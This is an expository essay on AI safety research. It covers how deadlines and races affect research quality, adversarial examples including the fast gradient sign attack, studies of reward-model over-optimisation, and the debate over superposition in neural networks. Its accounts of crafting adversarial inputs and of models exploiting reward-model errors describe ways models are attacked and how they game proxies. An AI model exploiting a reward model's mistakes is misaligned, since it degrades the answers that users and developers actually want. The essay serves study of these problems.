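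An invented example shows why a careful scientist might rush. Suppose that a project reaches a share 1 − 0.8ᵐ of its full quality after m months, and that a rival publishes first with probability p in any month, which makes the work worthless. The scientist then wants to maximize

(1 − p)ᵐ × (1 − 0.8ᵐ)

If p is 5%, the scientist does best to stop after about seven and a half months, at 81% of full quality. If p is 20%, a scientist who cares just as much about quality does best to stop after about three months, at 50% of full quality.

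Racing harms the most important projects most because they attract the most rivals, whereas a release deadline can shorten any project that has to finish before it, even one with no rivals. Quality problems caused by racing are also easier to fix in structural biology than in many other fields, since another group can later do better work on the same protein.

The Polaris A-1, a submarine-launched missile, is a closer match to a team with a release date. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering found surprisingly little new technology in it, especially compared with the later A-3. The office attributed this partly to a schedule that left no room for research with long lead times. The launch tube, for example, was based mainly on torpedo technology from before 1945. The missile was still an important addition to the fleet, which shows that a team can meet a deadline by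 using what it already knows and learn very little.

People in other weapons programmes learned more, partly because they had planned badly. The Army began developing the Lance missile after assurances that the necessary science and technology already existed, but about 41% of the events behind it came after development had started. For Minuteman II the figure was 60%. Development had exposed problems that people then had to solve. The solutions were probably mostly technology, as in the project as a whole, and nobody measured whether the schedule made them worse.

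### How far the comparison with AI safety holds

Neural networks are man-made, like missiles, but safety researchers have much less established theory than missile engineers had. Practical problems should therefore lead to basic questions more often in AI safety than they did in weapons research. Experiments are also easier, because a researcher with access to a model can run it repeatedly on the same input and change one part at a time.

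However, findings about neural networks may be less general than solid-state physics, which applies to every transistor. A fact about one language model may depend on its developer's data and methods. Patents and later citations are little help in judging whether a finding generalizes. The only way to find out is to repeat the work on other models.

Developers also replace their models within months, so the nine-year delay that the Hindsight teams found for directed basic research would span many generations of models. Research on AI probably comes into use much faster, but a finding about a single model may still be out of date before anyone builds on it. Because the field is young, anyone who traces current safety methods back to their origins will be tempted to use a short time limit, which favours directed research and would probably give too little credit to research done out of curiosity.

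Secrecy limits the comparison further. Most of the links that Li and colleagues found between grants and patents ran through published articles, and a company that keeps its findings secret doesn't publish them. Some knowledge still spreads under secrecy. Weapons researchers also worked in secret, and over 80% of the Hindsight events were used in more than one weapons system. But the weapons contractors shared a customer that benefited when knowledge spread between them, while AI companies compete for customers.

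Closed models also make it harder for researchers to continue their work elsewhere. In a sample of important scientific contributions from outside the circle of recognized experts, the Hindsight teams found a common pattern in which the researcher's peers disagreed about the merits of the approach, and the researcher moved away and found new funding. Someone who wants to study the inside of a company's most capable model can't easily do that, because another funder may be able to pay for the work but not provide access to the model.

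As for crowding out, company researchers who can choose a problem and publish the result are somewhat like the life scientists who patented. Those who have to work through a list of problems with the next release are more like Goldfarb's contractors. The studies do not show how many safety researchers are in each position.

The trade-off between time and quality should hold in any field, but poor work may be harder to detect in AI safety. Interpretability researchers have no agreed measure of quality like those in the Protein Data Bank. Outsiders also usually can't examine a closed model's activations, so they can't repeat a rushed analysis the way a second laboratory can study the same protein again.

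## Early cases: adversarial examples and over-optimised rewards

Research on two older problems in AI safety is easier to check because other people have had years to repeat it on their own models. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a network gets it wrong. *Reward over-optimisation* happens when developers train a model so hard towards a high score that its answers get worse. Both problems led researchers to general claims about learned systems, and later work has confirmed some parts of those claims better than others.

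### The discovery of adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for tiny pixel changes that would make a network give a correctly classified image a label of their choice. They found such changes for every image they tried, on every network they studied. In one set of examples, the network labelled every altered photograph an ostrich, although people could hardly see the changes.

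These changes sometimes fooled other networks too. In tests on handwritten digits, altered digits that fooled a network with two layers of 200 neurons also fooled a smaller network 20% of the time. Random noise about one and a half times as strong never fooled the smaller network. Some altered digits also fooled networks trained on a separate set of images.

Szegedy and colleagues presented adversarial examples as one of two counter-intuitive properties of neural networks, and stated no safety or commercial aim. They had expected a good classifier to tolerate tiny changes to its input. Adversarial examples became a safety problem later, because attackers could use them against deployed systems. We can therefore credit safety motives only with the later attempts to explain and fix the flaw.

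### The linearity account

Szegedy and colleagues thought adversarial examples were rare pockets among ordinary images, and other researchers attributed them to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that networks are instead vulnerable because they are too linear, meaning that their outputs change roughly in proportion to changes in their inputs.

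Suppose that an attacker shifts every input to a neuron by a small amount ε, upwards where the input's weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every shift then pushes the neuron's weighted total in the same direction, and the total rises by

ε × m × n

where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of inputs. With invented values of ε = 0.007 and m = 0.01, the total rises by 0.007 if there are 100 inputs and by 10.5 if there are 150,000, about as many as in a small colour photograph. No single pixel changes enough for anyone to notice.

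This account led to a quick way to make adversarial examples, the fast gradient sign method. The attacker calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the network's error, then shifts the pixel by ε in that direction. One network misclassified 89.4% of the digits that Goodfellow and colleagues altered in this way. When they included such digits in its training, the error rate on altered digits fell to 17.9%. Adding random noise of the same size to the training digits instead left it at 86% or more.

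The method worked better than the theory behind it. If the theory were exactly right, an image and its altered version would lie in the same region, within which the network is linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie in different regions, and that networks are unusually nonlinear in the direction of the attack. This doesn't rule out approximate linearity, since a path with many slight bends can still be nearly straight. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) gives linearity partial support, but only when combined with the requirement that a classifier's output probabilities add up to one.

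Even so, the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) lists several important attacks and defences based on the linearity account. As with saliency maps, the account's adoption showed that it was useful, but not that it was correct.

### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks are vulnerable because they learn real patterns that people don't notice. They defined a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(image) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the most damaging small change to each image. A useful feature that isn't robust in this sense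 is called non-robust.

To test whether such features exist, they trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then chose a new class for each training photograph and altered the photograph slightly until the classifier predicted that class. They labelled the altered photograph with the new class, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these photographs and tested it on unaltered ones with correct labels.

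They chose the new classes either at random or by a fixed rule, such as assigning every dog to the cat class. They also repeated the experiment on a restricted version of ImageNet, a larger collection of images.

| Training photographs | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on normal ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
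| Altered, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule gives the lowest accuracy but the best evidence, because everything a person can see in the photographs points to the wrong answer. A network that learned from the visible dogs would call real dogs cats and get almost everything wrong. Random guessing would get 10% of the CIFAR-10 photographs right, so a score of 43.7% means that the tiny alterations contained patterns that also help to identify real cats.

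These patterns would also explain why adversarial examples transfer. Networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same patterns, so a change that disturbs them in one network disturbs them in others. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five different designs on the altered photographs. The designs that learned most from the photographs were also fooled most often by adversarial examples from the original network.

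If they are right, interpretability researchers cannot give an explanation that is both meaningful to people and faithful to the network as long as the network relies on patterns that mean nothing to people. But people may be able to make some sense of some of these patterns. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), people who had to guess which label a computer would give to adversarial images did much better than chance on most of them.

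### The published replies

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to test the result and published six comments, none of which reported a failed replication. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran were both sceptical at first, but each independently rebuilt the experiment and got it to work.

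The critics mostly questioned what the result meant. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the alterations had added faint traces of visible features. He found that such traces could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy when the new classes were random, but found no evidence that the traces mattered when the classes followed the fixed rule.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are unaltered. Wallace trained a network briefly, had it label its own training photographs and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on those photographs and their wrong labels classified 49.7% of normal photographs correctly. Wallace concluded that labels from a trained network pass on some of what it has learned, and that the original experiment was a special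 case of this. Ilyas and colleagues agreed that the labels pass on features, but replied that a network could not learn to classify normal photographs this way unless those features were useful.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made the most informative comparison. He looked for alterations that would fool one network while ten others still gave the right answer. These fooled the target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas the usual kind of alteration fooled a newly trained network 52.1% of the time. He then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with his alterations. The new network scored only 2.5% on normal photographs and learned to give the visible objects their wrong names.

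Some adversarial examples are therefore quirks of a single network. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed otherwise. They had already compared how much networks learn from altered images with how often the alterations transfer to other networks, and when they added Nakkiran's photographs, the result fit the existing trend. Wallace's account explains this case less well, because Nakkiran's labels also came from a trained network, yet the new network learned almost nothing from them about the correct classes.

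### Where the features claim stands

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, describe the features theory as widely accepted and replicate its main experiment. They also measure how often examples like Nakkiran's occur by checking whether an alteration changes the answers of four other networks trained the same way. Many weak attacks exploit quirks of the target network, while stronger attacks mostly exploit shared features.

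Another of the 2019 results has held up less well. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set meant to contain only robust features, and reported that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust network. Crawford and colleagues tested such a network against attacks that shift each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. The network classified 2% of the images correctly, compared with 61.6% for a network trained on adversarial examples. Crawford and colleagues found that the training set still contained non-robust features.

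*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the theory to new kinds of images. But the cause of transfer may be more complicated than the theory implies. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarial examples made on networks trained to resist attack transfer better than those made on ordinary networks, possibly because resistant networks share more meaningful features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers superposition as a rival explanation.

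The claim that networks use predictive patterns people overlook does well on the four tests. It correctly predicted the results for Nakkiran's photographs, which nobody had used to develop it, and it holds across several network designs and types of image. It also held up under controls for leaked features and wrong labels, and other researchers have built on it. The broader claim that such patterns explain adversarial examples in general is wrong, because Nakkiran produced many that have another cause.

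### Reward models and how they fail

Reinforcement learning from human feedback requires far more ratings than people can supply. Developers therefore ask people to compare a limited number of pairs of answers, and train a *reward model* to predict their choices. The reward model gives each answer a score. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

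so they should prefer an answer that scores one point higher about 73% of the time.

Developers can use these scores in two main ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the scores replace people's ratings during training. Both methods also favour answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the reward model may give high scores to answers that are far too long.

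Researchers had often seen this happen but had not measured it carefully, because human comparisons are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters (weights) and compared 100,000 pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and checked the results with the gold model.

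They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which expresses how far the probabilities of different answers have moved from those of the starting model. For best-of-n selection it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed two formulas:

Best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

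The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. For example, with the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the formula for best-of-n selection becomes R = d − 0.25d². Its slope, 1 − 0.5d, is zero at d = 2, so the gold score peaks there.

| d | Answers to choose from (n) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0 |

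Choosing from 22,000 answers would thus give no better results than choosing from six. In reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), which is about 20 for the same α and β. The fitted constants differ between the methods, but reinforcement learning did need much more KL divergence both to improve the answers and to make them worse.

Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error, which makes a good fit less impressive. But they chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. They also found that β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. They suggested that β mainly reflects mistakes on answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, so larger reward models appear to make fewer such mistakes.

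However, they found no satisfactory formula for the small reward models' own scores, or for how α and β depend on the number of comparisons. The formula for reinforcement learning also can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. A common safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the starting model, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although this may depend on the training settings.

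### Later tests of the formulas

Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall with these methods. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted well and had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the same form as the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than either exact formula.

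Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived part of the pattern from theory. They assumed that the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With a KL divergence of at most K and M comparisons, the average improvement over the starting model can't exceed

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. When K is the smaller term, the limit is proportional to √K, which is d. This explains why the gold score at first rises roughly in proportion to d in best-of-n selection.

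When the number of comparisons sets the limit, adding more raises it very slowly. With p = 0.5, doubling the limit set by 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion comparisons. Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, one based on log M explained 99.0%, and one based on √M explained 80.3%. The evidence for slow growth is therefore much stronger than the evidence for its exact form.

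The theory does not explain the later fall, because a reward model that used its comparisons optimally would never cause one. It also treats optimisation as choosing among random numbers using imperfect information, which has little to do with neural networks in particular. Most of the formulas' information about networks is in β, the part that reflects how reward models fail on unfamiliar answers.

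The over-optimisation result predicts well, at least for best-of-n selection, and the general pattern holds across several kinds of model and training method. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the result to warn that a high reward-model score is not enough. Comparisons with rival formulas have left the exact forms in doubt. The largest gap is that the gold model is itself only a model. Gao and colleagues warned that it might make some of the same mistakes as the smaller reward models, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

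### Aims, settings and deadlines

| Work | Aim | Setting | Release deadline | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues | To study odd properties of networks | Google, Facebook and universities | None mentioned | The result contradicted their expectations |
| Goodfellow and colleagues | To explain adversarial examples and resist them | Google | None mentioned | They designed tests of an explanation |
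| Ilyas and colleagues | To explain adversarial examples | MIT, with public and company funding | None mentioned | They designed tests of an explanation |
| Gao and colleagues | To predict safe amounts of optimisation and help build theory | OpenAI | None mentioned | They planned the measurements but not the formulas |

Both cases are evidence for Stokes and Rosenberg's argument that a practical problem can supply a good research question, but neither shows what researchers discover under deployment pressure. Researchers found adversarial examples out of curiosity, then kept working on an explanation for years because they wanted to solve the problem.

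Of these early studies, the one by Gao and colleagues was the closest to work on a product, since it used the same set-up as InstructGPT, OpenAI's model for following instructions. They planned the study, whereas some later findings about fine-tuning took researchers by surprise. But to make enough measurements for a general formula, they had to replace human judgement, although that was what a developer would most want to know about. They hoped that the results would help to prevent dangerous behaviour in future systems. A company without that concern would still want to know when more training makes its product worse, so somebody might well have measured the effect for commercial reasons.

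## Superposition: a general claim about representation that came from safety work

The superposition hypothesis is that a network fits in more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. It is more general than either of those early results because it concerns how neural networks store information of any kind. It came out of an attempt to interpret an image model one neuron at a time, and interpretability researchers spent several years building methods around it. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped propose the hypothesis, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and much of the field had misread the evidence.

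### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI were reverse-engineering InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. Their paper *Zoom In* made three claims, summarised in *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability*: features are the basic units of a network, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different models.

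Some neurons didn't fit this picture. The best known, 4e:55, responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron *polysemantic* because it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. You can't tell from 4e:55's activity alone whether the image contains a cat or a car, and any circuit that runs through the neuron is hard to follow. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes polysemantic neurons as a significant barrier to the original project.

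According to *Features*, a textbook chapter by ttsugriy, researchers considered whether the neuron that responded to both cats and cars was detecting a shared quality, such as being curved or sleek, but snakes and ferrets didn't activate it. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives what became the usual view, that the neuron happened to represent two unrelated features.

Olah and colleagues suggested a reason. They had traced a circuit in which one layer had a neuron for cars, and the next layer seemed to spread the car feature over several neurons that mostly detected dogs. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same part of a photograph, so later neurons could still distinguish them. They called this superposition, and it would let the network save space with little downside.

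Parts of the idea were older. Besides the sparse coding research of the 1990s, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues had studied words with several meanings, such as "tie", with no safety aim. They argued in 2018 that the list of numbers a language model learns for such a word is roughly a weighted sum of separate lists, one for each meaning, and that sparse coding could recover them. No one had yet explained when a network would store features this way.

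### The toy model

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks on features they had made up, because nobody has a complete list of the features in a model such as InceptionV1. Each feature was zero in most inputs and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The *sparsity* of a feature is the share of inputs in which it is zero. Many real features are very sparse. For example, few photographs contain a car, and few sentences mention the Titanic.

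The network had to compress the list of features into a shorter list and then rebuild the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the list of features, h is the shorter list and x′ is the reconstruction. W is a table of weights in which each column gives the direction the network uses to store one feature. Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, b contains an adjustable offset for each feature, and ReLU replaces negative totals with zero. Training reduced the squared difference between x and x′, counting errors more heavily for features to which the researchers had assigned more importance.

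Without the ReLU step, a network with two dimensions (two numbers in h) stored only the two most important features. With ReLU, the result depended on sparsity. A network with five features and two dimensions stored only two features, at right angles, when all five were always active. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90% it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

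The pentagon works because neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and all other pairs are 144 degrees apart. Two directions of equal length overlap by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the other pairs. For simplicity, suppose each feature is either 1 (on) or 0 (off). When one feature is on, its own total is 1, its two neighbours' totals are 0.31 and the remaining two are −0.81. ReLU removes the negative totals. An offset of −0.31 removes the neighbours' totals too, but lowers the true feature to 0.69. Multiplying everything by about 1.45 (1/0.69) brings it back to 1, so the reconstruction is perfect.

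The arrangement fails when two features are on together. If they are neighbours, both come out as 1.45. If they aren't, the network misses both of them and reports the feature between them, which is off, as 0.45. But when each feature is on 5% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least two of the five are on is

1 − 0.95⁵ − 5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴

or about 2%.

A network could instead give each of two features its own dimension and guess the average value for each of the other three. The table compares this plan with the pentagon, using the offset and scale worked out above. Each error is the mean squared error summed over the five features.

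| How often each feature is on | Chance that two or more are on | Error with the pentagon | Error with two features stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| 25% | 37% | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 81% | 1.51 | 0.75 |

The pentagon is much better for rare features and much worse for common ones, and the better plan changes when features are on a little over 25% of the time. The best choice switches suddenly at that point, even though each plan's error changes smoothly. Elhage and colleagues found a similar switch in trained networks. With two features and one dimension, a network either ignored one feature or stored both in opposite directions, and a small change in sparsity or importance could switch it between the two. They called this a phase change, by analogy with water turning to ice.

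They also found that features form regular shapes in larger networks. In a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features formed small groups, each with its own dimensions. A feature in an opposite pair gets half a dimension, one in a triangle two thirds, and one in a tetrahedron three quarters. As sparsity increased, features tended to settle at these fractions instead of passing smoothly through the values in between.

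The experiment shows that a network can use superposition and under what conditions, but not that large networks do. Most of the toy features were independent, so the network could not save space by grouping similar ones. A real network can, because some of the features it represents are related, such as those for cats and dogs. When Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks on features that tended to occur together, some of the networks merged those features into one direction.

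### Evidence from larger networks

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) tested whether the toy results held in full-scale language models, using probes that could read only a few neurons at a time. If one neuron is enough to detect a feature, that feature probably has its own neuron, whereas detecting a feature in superposition takes several. The study found clear examples of both.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small one-layer language model whose neurons they found hard to interpret. They used a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned items) to extract many interpretable features from combinations of neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors* applied the same tool to InceptionV1. The original project had found neurons that detected curves at various angles, with some angles missing, and the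 new features filled some of the gaps. This is good evidence that combinations of neurons can represent features that no single neuron does. It is weaker evidence that the neurons were mixing unrelated things, since all these features detected curves.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, January 2026) treats widespread polysemanticity as a basic obstacle to explaining the neurons of large language models and proposes a way around it.

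### Cammarata's rereading

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, published a 26,000-word essay on 15 October 2026 that he presents as a working hypothesis. He returned to the images that activate 4e:55, which he had seen hundreds of times, and looked for a single thing they might have in common. He proposed a V shape, which appears in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to the corners of pool tables and the noses of bullet trains. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. His proposal is consistent with the earlier finding that snakes and ferrets didn't activate the neuron, which ruled out curved shapes but not pointed ones.

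Cammarata also rejects the evidence from the circuit that first suggested superposition. The car feature does appear to spread into the dog neurons, but he says no later neuron recovers it from their combined activity, which would have to happen if the network were storing cars there. He knows of no other published circuit that could serve as evidence.

A third argument comes from training new versions of InceptionV1. Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer. Cammarata made the kinds of design changes that engineers have since adopted to help deep layers learn, but kept the model size and training data the same. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer then became easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had made the original layer hard to interpret, the new versions should have had the same problem, because they had no more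 neurons.

Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The toy model suggests that a smaller network should pack in more unrelated features, but he found that its neurons covered broader concepts instead. For example, a small network had one neuron for all cars, while a large one had several neurons for particular kinds of car. This is the best evidence against superposition as the cause of polysemantic neurons in this model, although it rests on his judgement of what is easy to interpret.

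For the mixtures that remain, he proposes *recursive generalization*. A neuron first responds to one pattern, then during training comes to respond to related patterns, each of which may lead to more. One neuron in a language model started by detecting "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron might think these patterns were unrelated. Cammarata and others first suggested the idea in a 2021 paper on image models, but at the time he hadn't watched neurons develop during training.

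Some neurons appeared to respond to a mixture of unrelated things only because the tools for studying them were poor. One neuron in a language model responded to "pr" and also to strings of seemingly random characters, which turned out to be encoded web addresses containing "pr" words. Another seemed to respond to several things besides the Titanic, but it was often responding where the next word was "boat". The tool did not reveal this because it showed only the text before each activation.

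Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes a later part of the essay, where Cammarata says he now thinks of each neuron as a gate that lets only some information through, and no longer as a noun such as "car" or "curve".

### Why the percentages are not comparable

The evidence for the essay that the press repeated most widely was a jump in the share of neurons that people could interpret, from 1.7% in 2023 to 70% or 90% in 2026, though these figures come from different tests.

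| Model | Year | What researchers judged | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2023 | All 307,200 neurons | An explanation had to predict the neuron's activations with a score above 0.7 | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2026 | A random sample of 500 neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | Neuron poles, in preliminary audits | One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |

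The 1.7% comes from a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI. Willison (2023) described how the researchers used GPT-4 to analyse the neurons of the much older GPT-2. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each neuron, then predicted the neuron's activations from the explanation alone. The score was close to a correlation, so a score of 0.7 meant that the predictions explained nearly half of the variation in activations. A neuron with a single obvious meaning could fail because GPT-4 explained it badly or predicted badly. The 2026 test accepted neurons with several related meanings and didn't require any predictions.

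The 2023 and 2026 results are both for GPT-2 XL, and sampling 500 neurons adds a margin of error of only about four percentage points either way, which is too small to explain the difference between them. Better tools and a looser standard could explain it, but nobody can separate their effects without scoring the same neurons with both methods.

The Qwen figure also counts poles instead of whole neurons. Neurons in that model can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, and Cammarata judges each end, or pole, separately. A neuron with one job at its positive pole and an unrelated job at its negative pole would therefore count as two clean poles. He estimates that another 7% of poles have two related jobs and that he can't yet explain 2–4%. He reports similar results for Kimi K3, a model with trillions of parameters.

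In a footnote, Cammarata concedes that the numbers depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what one regards as a single thing. Using only strong activations in a few small sets, he puts the share that are not arbitrary mixtures at about 97%. He included a number mainly because early readers wanted one.

### Objections

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. The objection has some force because a few steps of association can link almost any two things, as in the path from "iy" to "do it yourself", and looser links make it harder for any neuron to count as an arbitrary mixture. Cammarata would reply that he can watch the path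 develop during training, which is better evidence than a resemblance noticed afterwards, but his published percentages come from audits of finished models.

Nanda also worries that knowing what a neuron does by itself may not reveal what it does in combination with others. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world whenever a neuron for socks is also active.

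Other critics think the essay has little bearing on the main difficulty. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's estimates, because labeling every neuron would still leave most of the interactions between neurons unexplained.

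Zvi Mowshowitz collected the reactions in his newsletter, thezvi. He considers the essay an important advance but agrees that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a fair comparison. He quotes an observer who noticed that people at OpenAI outside interpretability were ecstatic, while interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, thought the essay was merely fine. Gao and Hilton had worked together earlier on the reward over-optimisation study.

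Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. He had originally written that 4e:55 was a V-shape neuron and not a cat and car neuron. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he clarified that it still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as the feature they share. The revised claim is easier to defend, but it brings him closer to Nanda, since both can now agree on what activates the neuron. They still disagree about whether the shared shape explains the activation. To settle this, someone would have to measure how strongly V shapes on plain backgrounds activate the neuron compared with cats and cars.

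### Later tests

Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper on 10 November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) study Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model with 35 billion parameters. They first switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in its expert modules on each run. This raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, so its predictions seem to depend mostly on strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe. However, the error is an average over ordinary text, so it could stay almost the same even if the model lost a rare behaviour that depended on weak activations, and safety researchers care about rare behaviour.

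Next they traced what each neuron did in different contexts and grouped the results into modes, or kinds of function. They found that most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others, but conceded that some are genuinely polysemantic.

They also tested predictions, whereas the essay's percentages did not come from such tests. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and another model used it to predict whether the neuron would be active in a given passage. The model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This comparison is fairly easy, since even a description as vague as "sport" would separate a passage about football from most random text.

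In a more demanding test, they switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its strong activations with values guessed from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. Agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be unlikely if the descriptions only summarised the examples they came from.

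Shone and Dunlap (2026) provided a check in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, as researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, where Elhage and colleagues had built the toy model. They looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. Each time a neuron is active, it adds the same pattern to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. If that pattern mixed unrelated concepts, the neuron would add all of them at once. Shone and Dunlap found such mixing in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

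A neuron's output matters because a neuron can be polysemantic in its inputs but have one meaning in its output. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in a question about the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it pushes the model to answer "John".

Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that individual neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also found that steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. Neurons are therefore useful without extra training, but they don't make the trained tools obsolete.

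### What would survive if Cammarata is right

The toy result would still hold, because it is about small networks with features that the researchers chose, and the essay doesn't contradict it. Cammarata claims that real networks mostly solve a different problem, in which related concepts can share a neuron.

Part of the claim about real networks would probably still hold too. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes between the observation that neurons respond to several unrelated concepts and superposition, which is one possible explanation for it. A network can have one without the other. In GPT-2 XL, for example, all 307,200 neurons write to a residual stream of 1,600 numbers, which has room for at most 1,600 directions at right angles to each other. If 70% of the neurons have one main meaning, about 215,000 neurons with a main meaning write to those 1,600 dimensions.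 The directions they write to have to overlap unless, on average, well over a hundred neurons share each direction. Some of the overlap may be between related meanings, but there would be far more directions than dimensions even if every neuron were easy to interpret.

The step from superposition to polysemantic neurons would fail, and with it the belief that researchers have to untangle a network before they can study it.

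The older claim that superposition explains polysemantic neurons does poorly overall on the four tests. It suggested that researchers would find features spread over several neurons, and they found some. But it also implied that smaller versions of InceptionV1 would have more polysemantic neurons, and Cammarata did not find this. How polysemantic the neurons were depended on the network's design, so the claim doesn't hold across models. The original evidence was one circuit and a handful of neurons, and the checks had ruled out only a few properties that a neuron's different triggers might share. The claim easily passes the test of uptake, since much of the field built on it. Saliency maps were also widely taken up but did poorly on the other tests.

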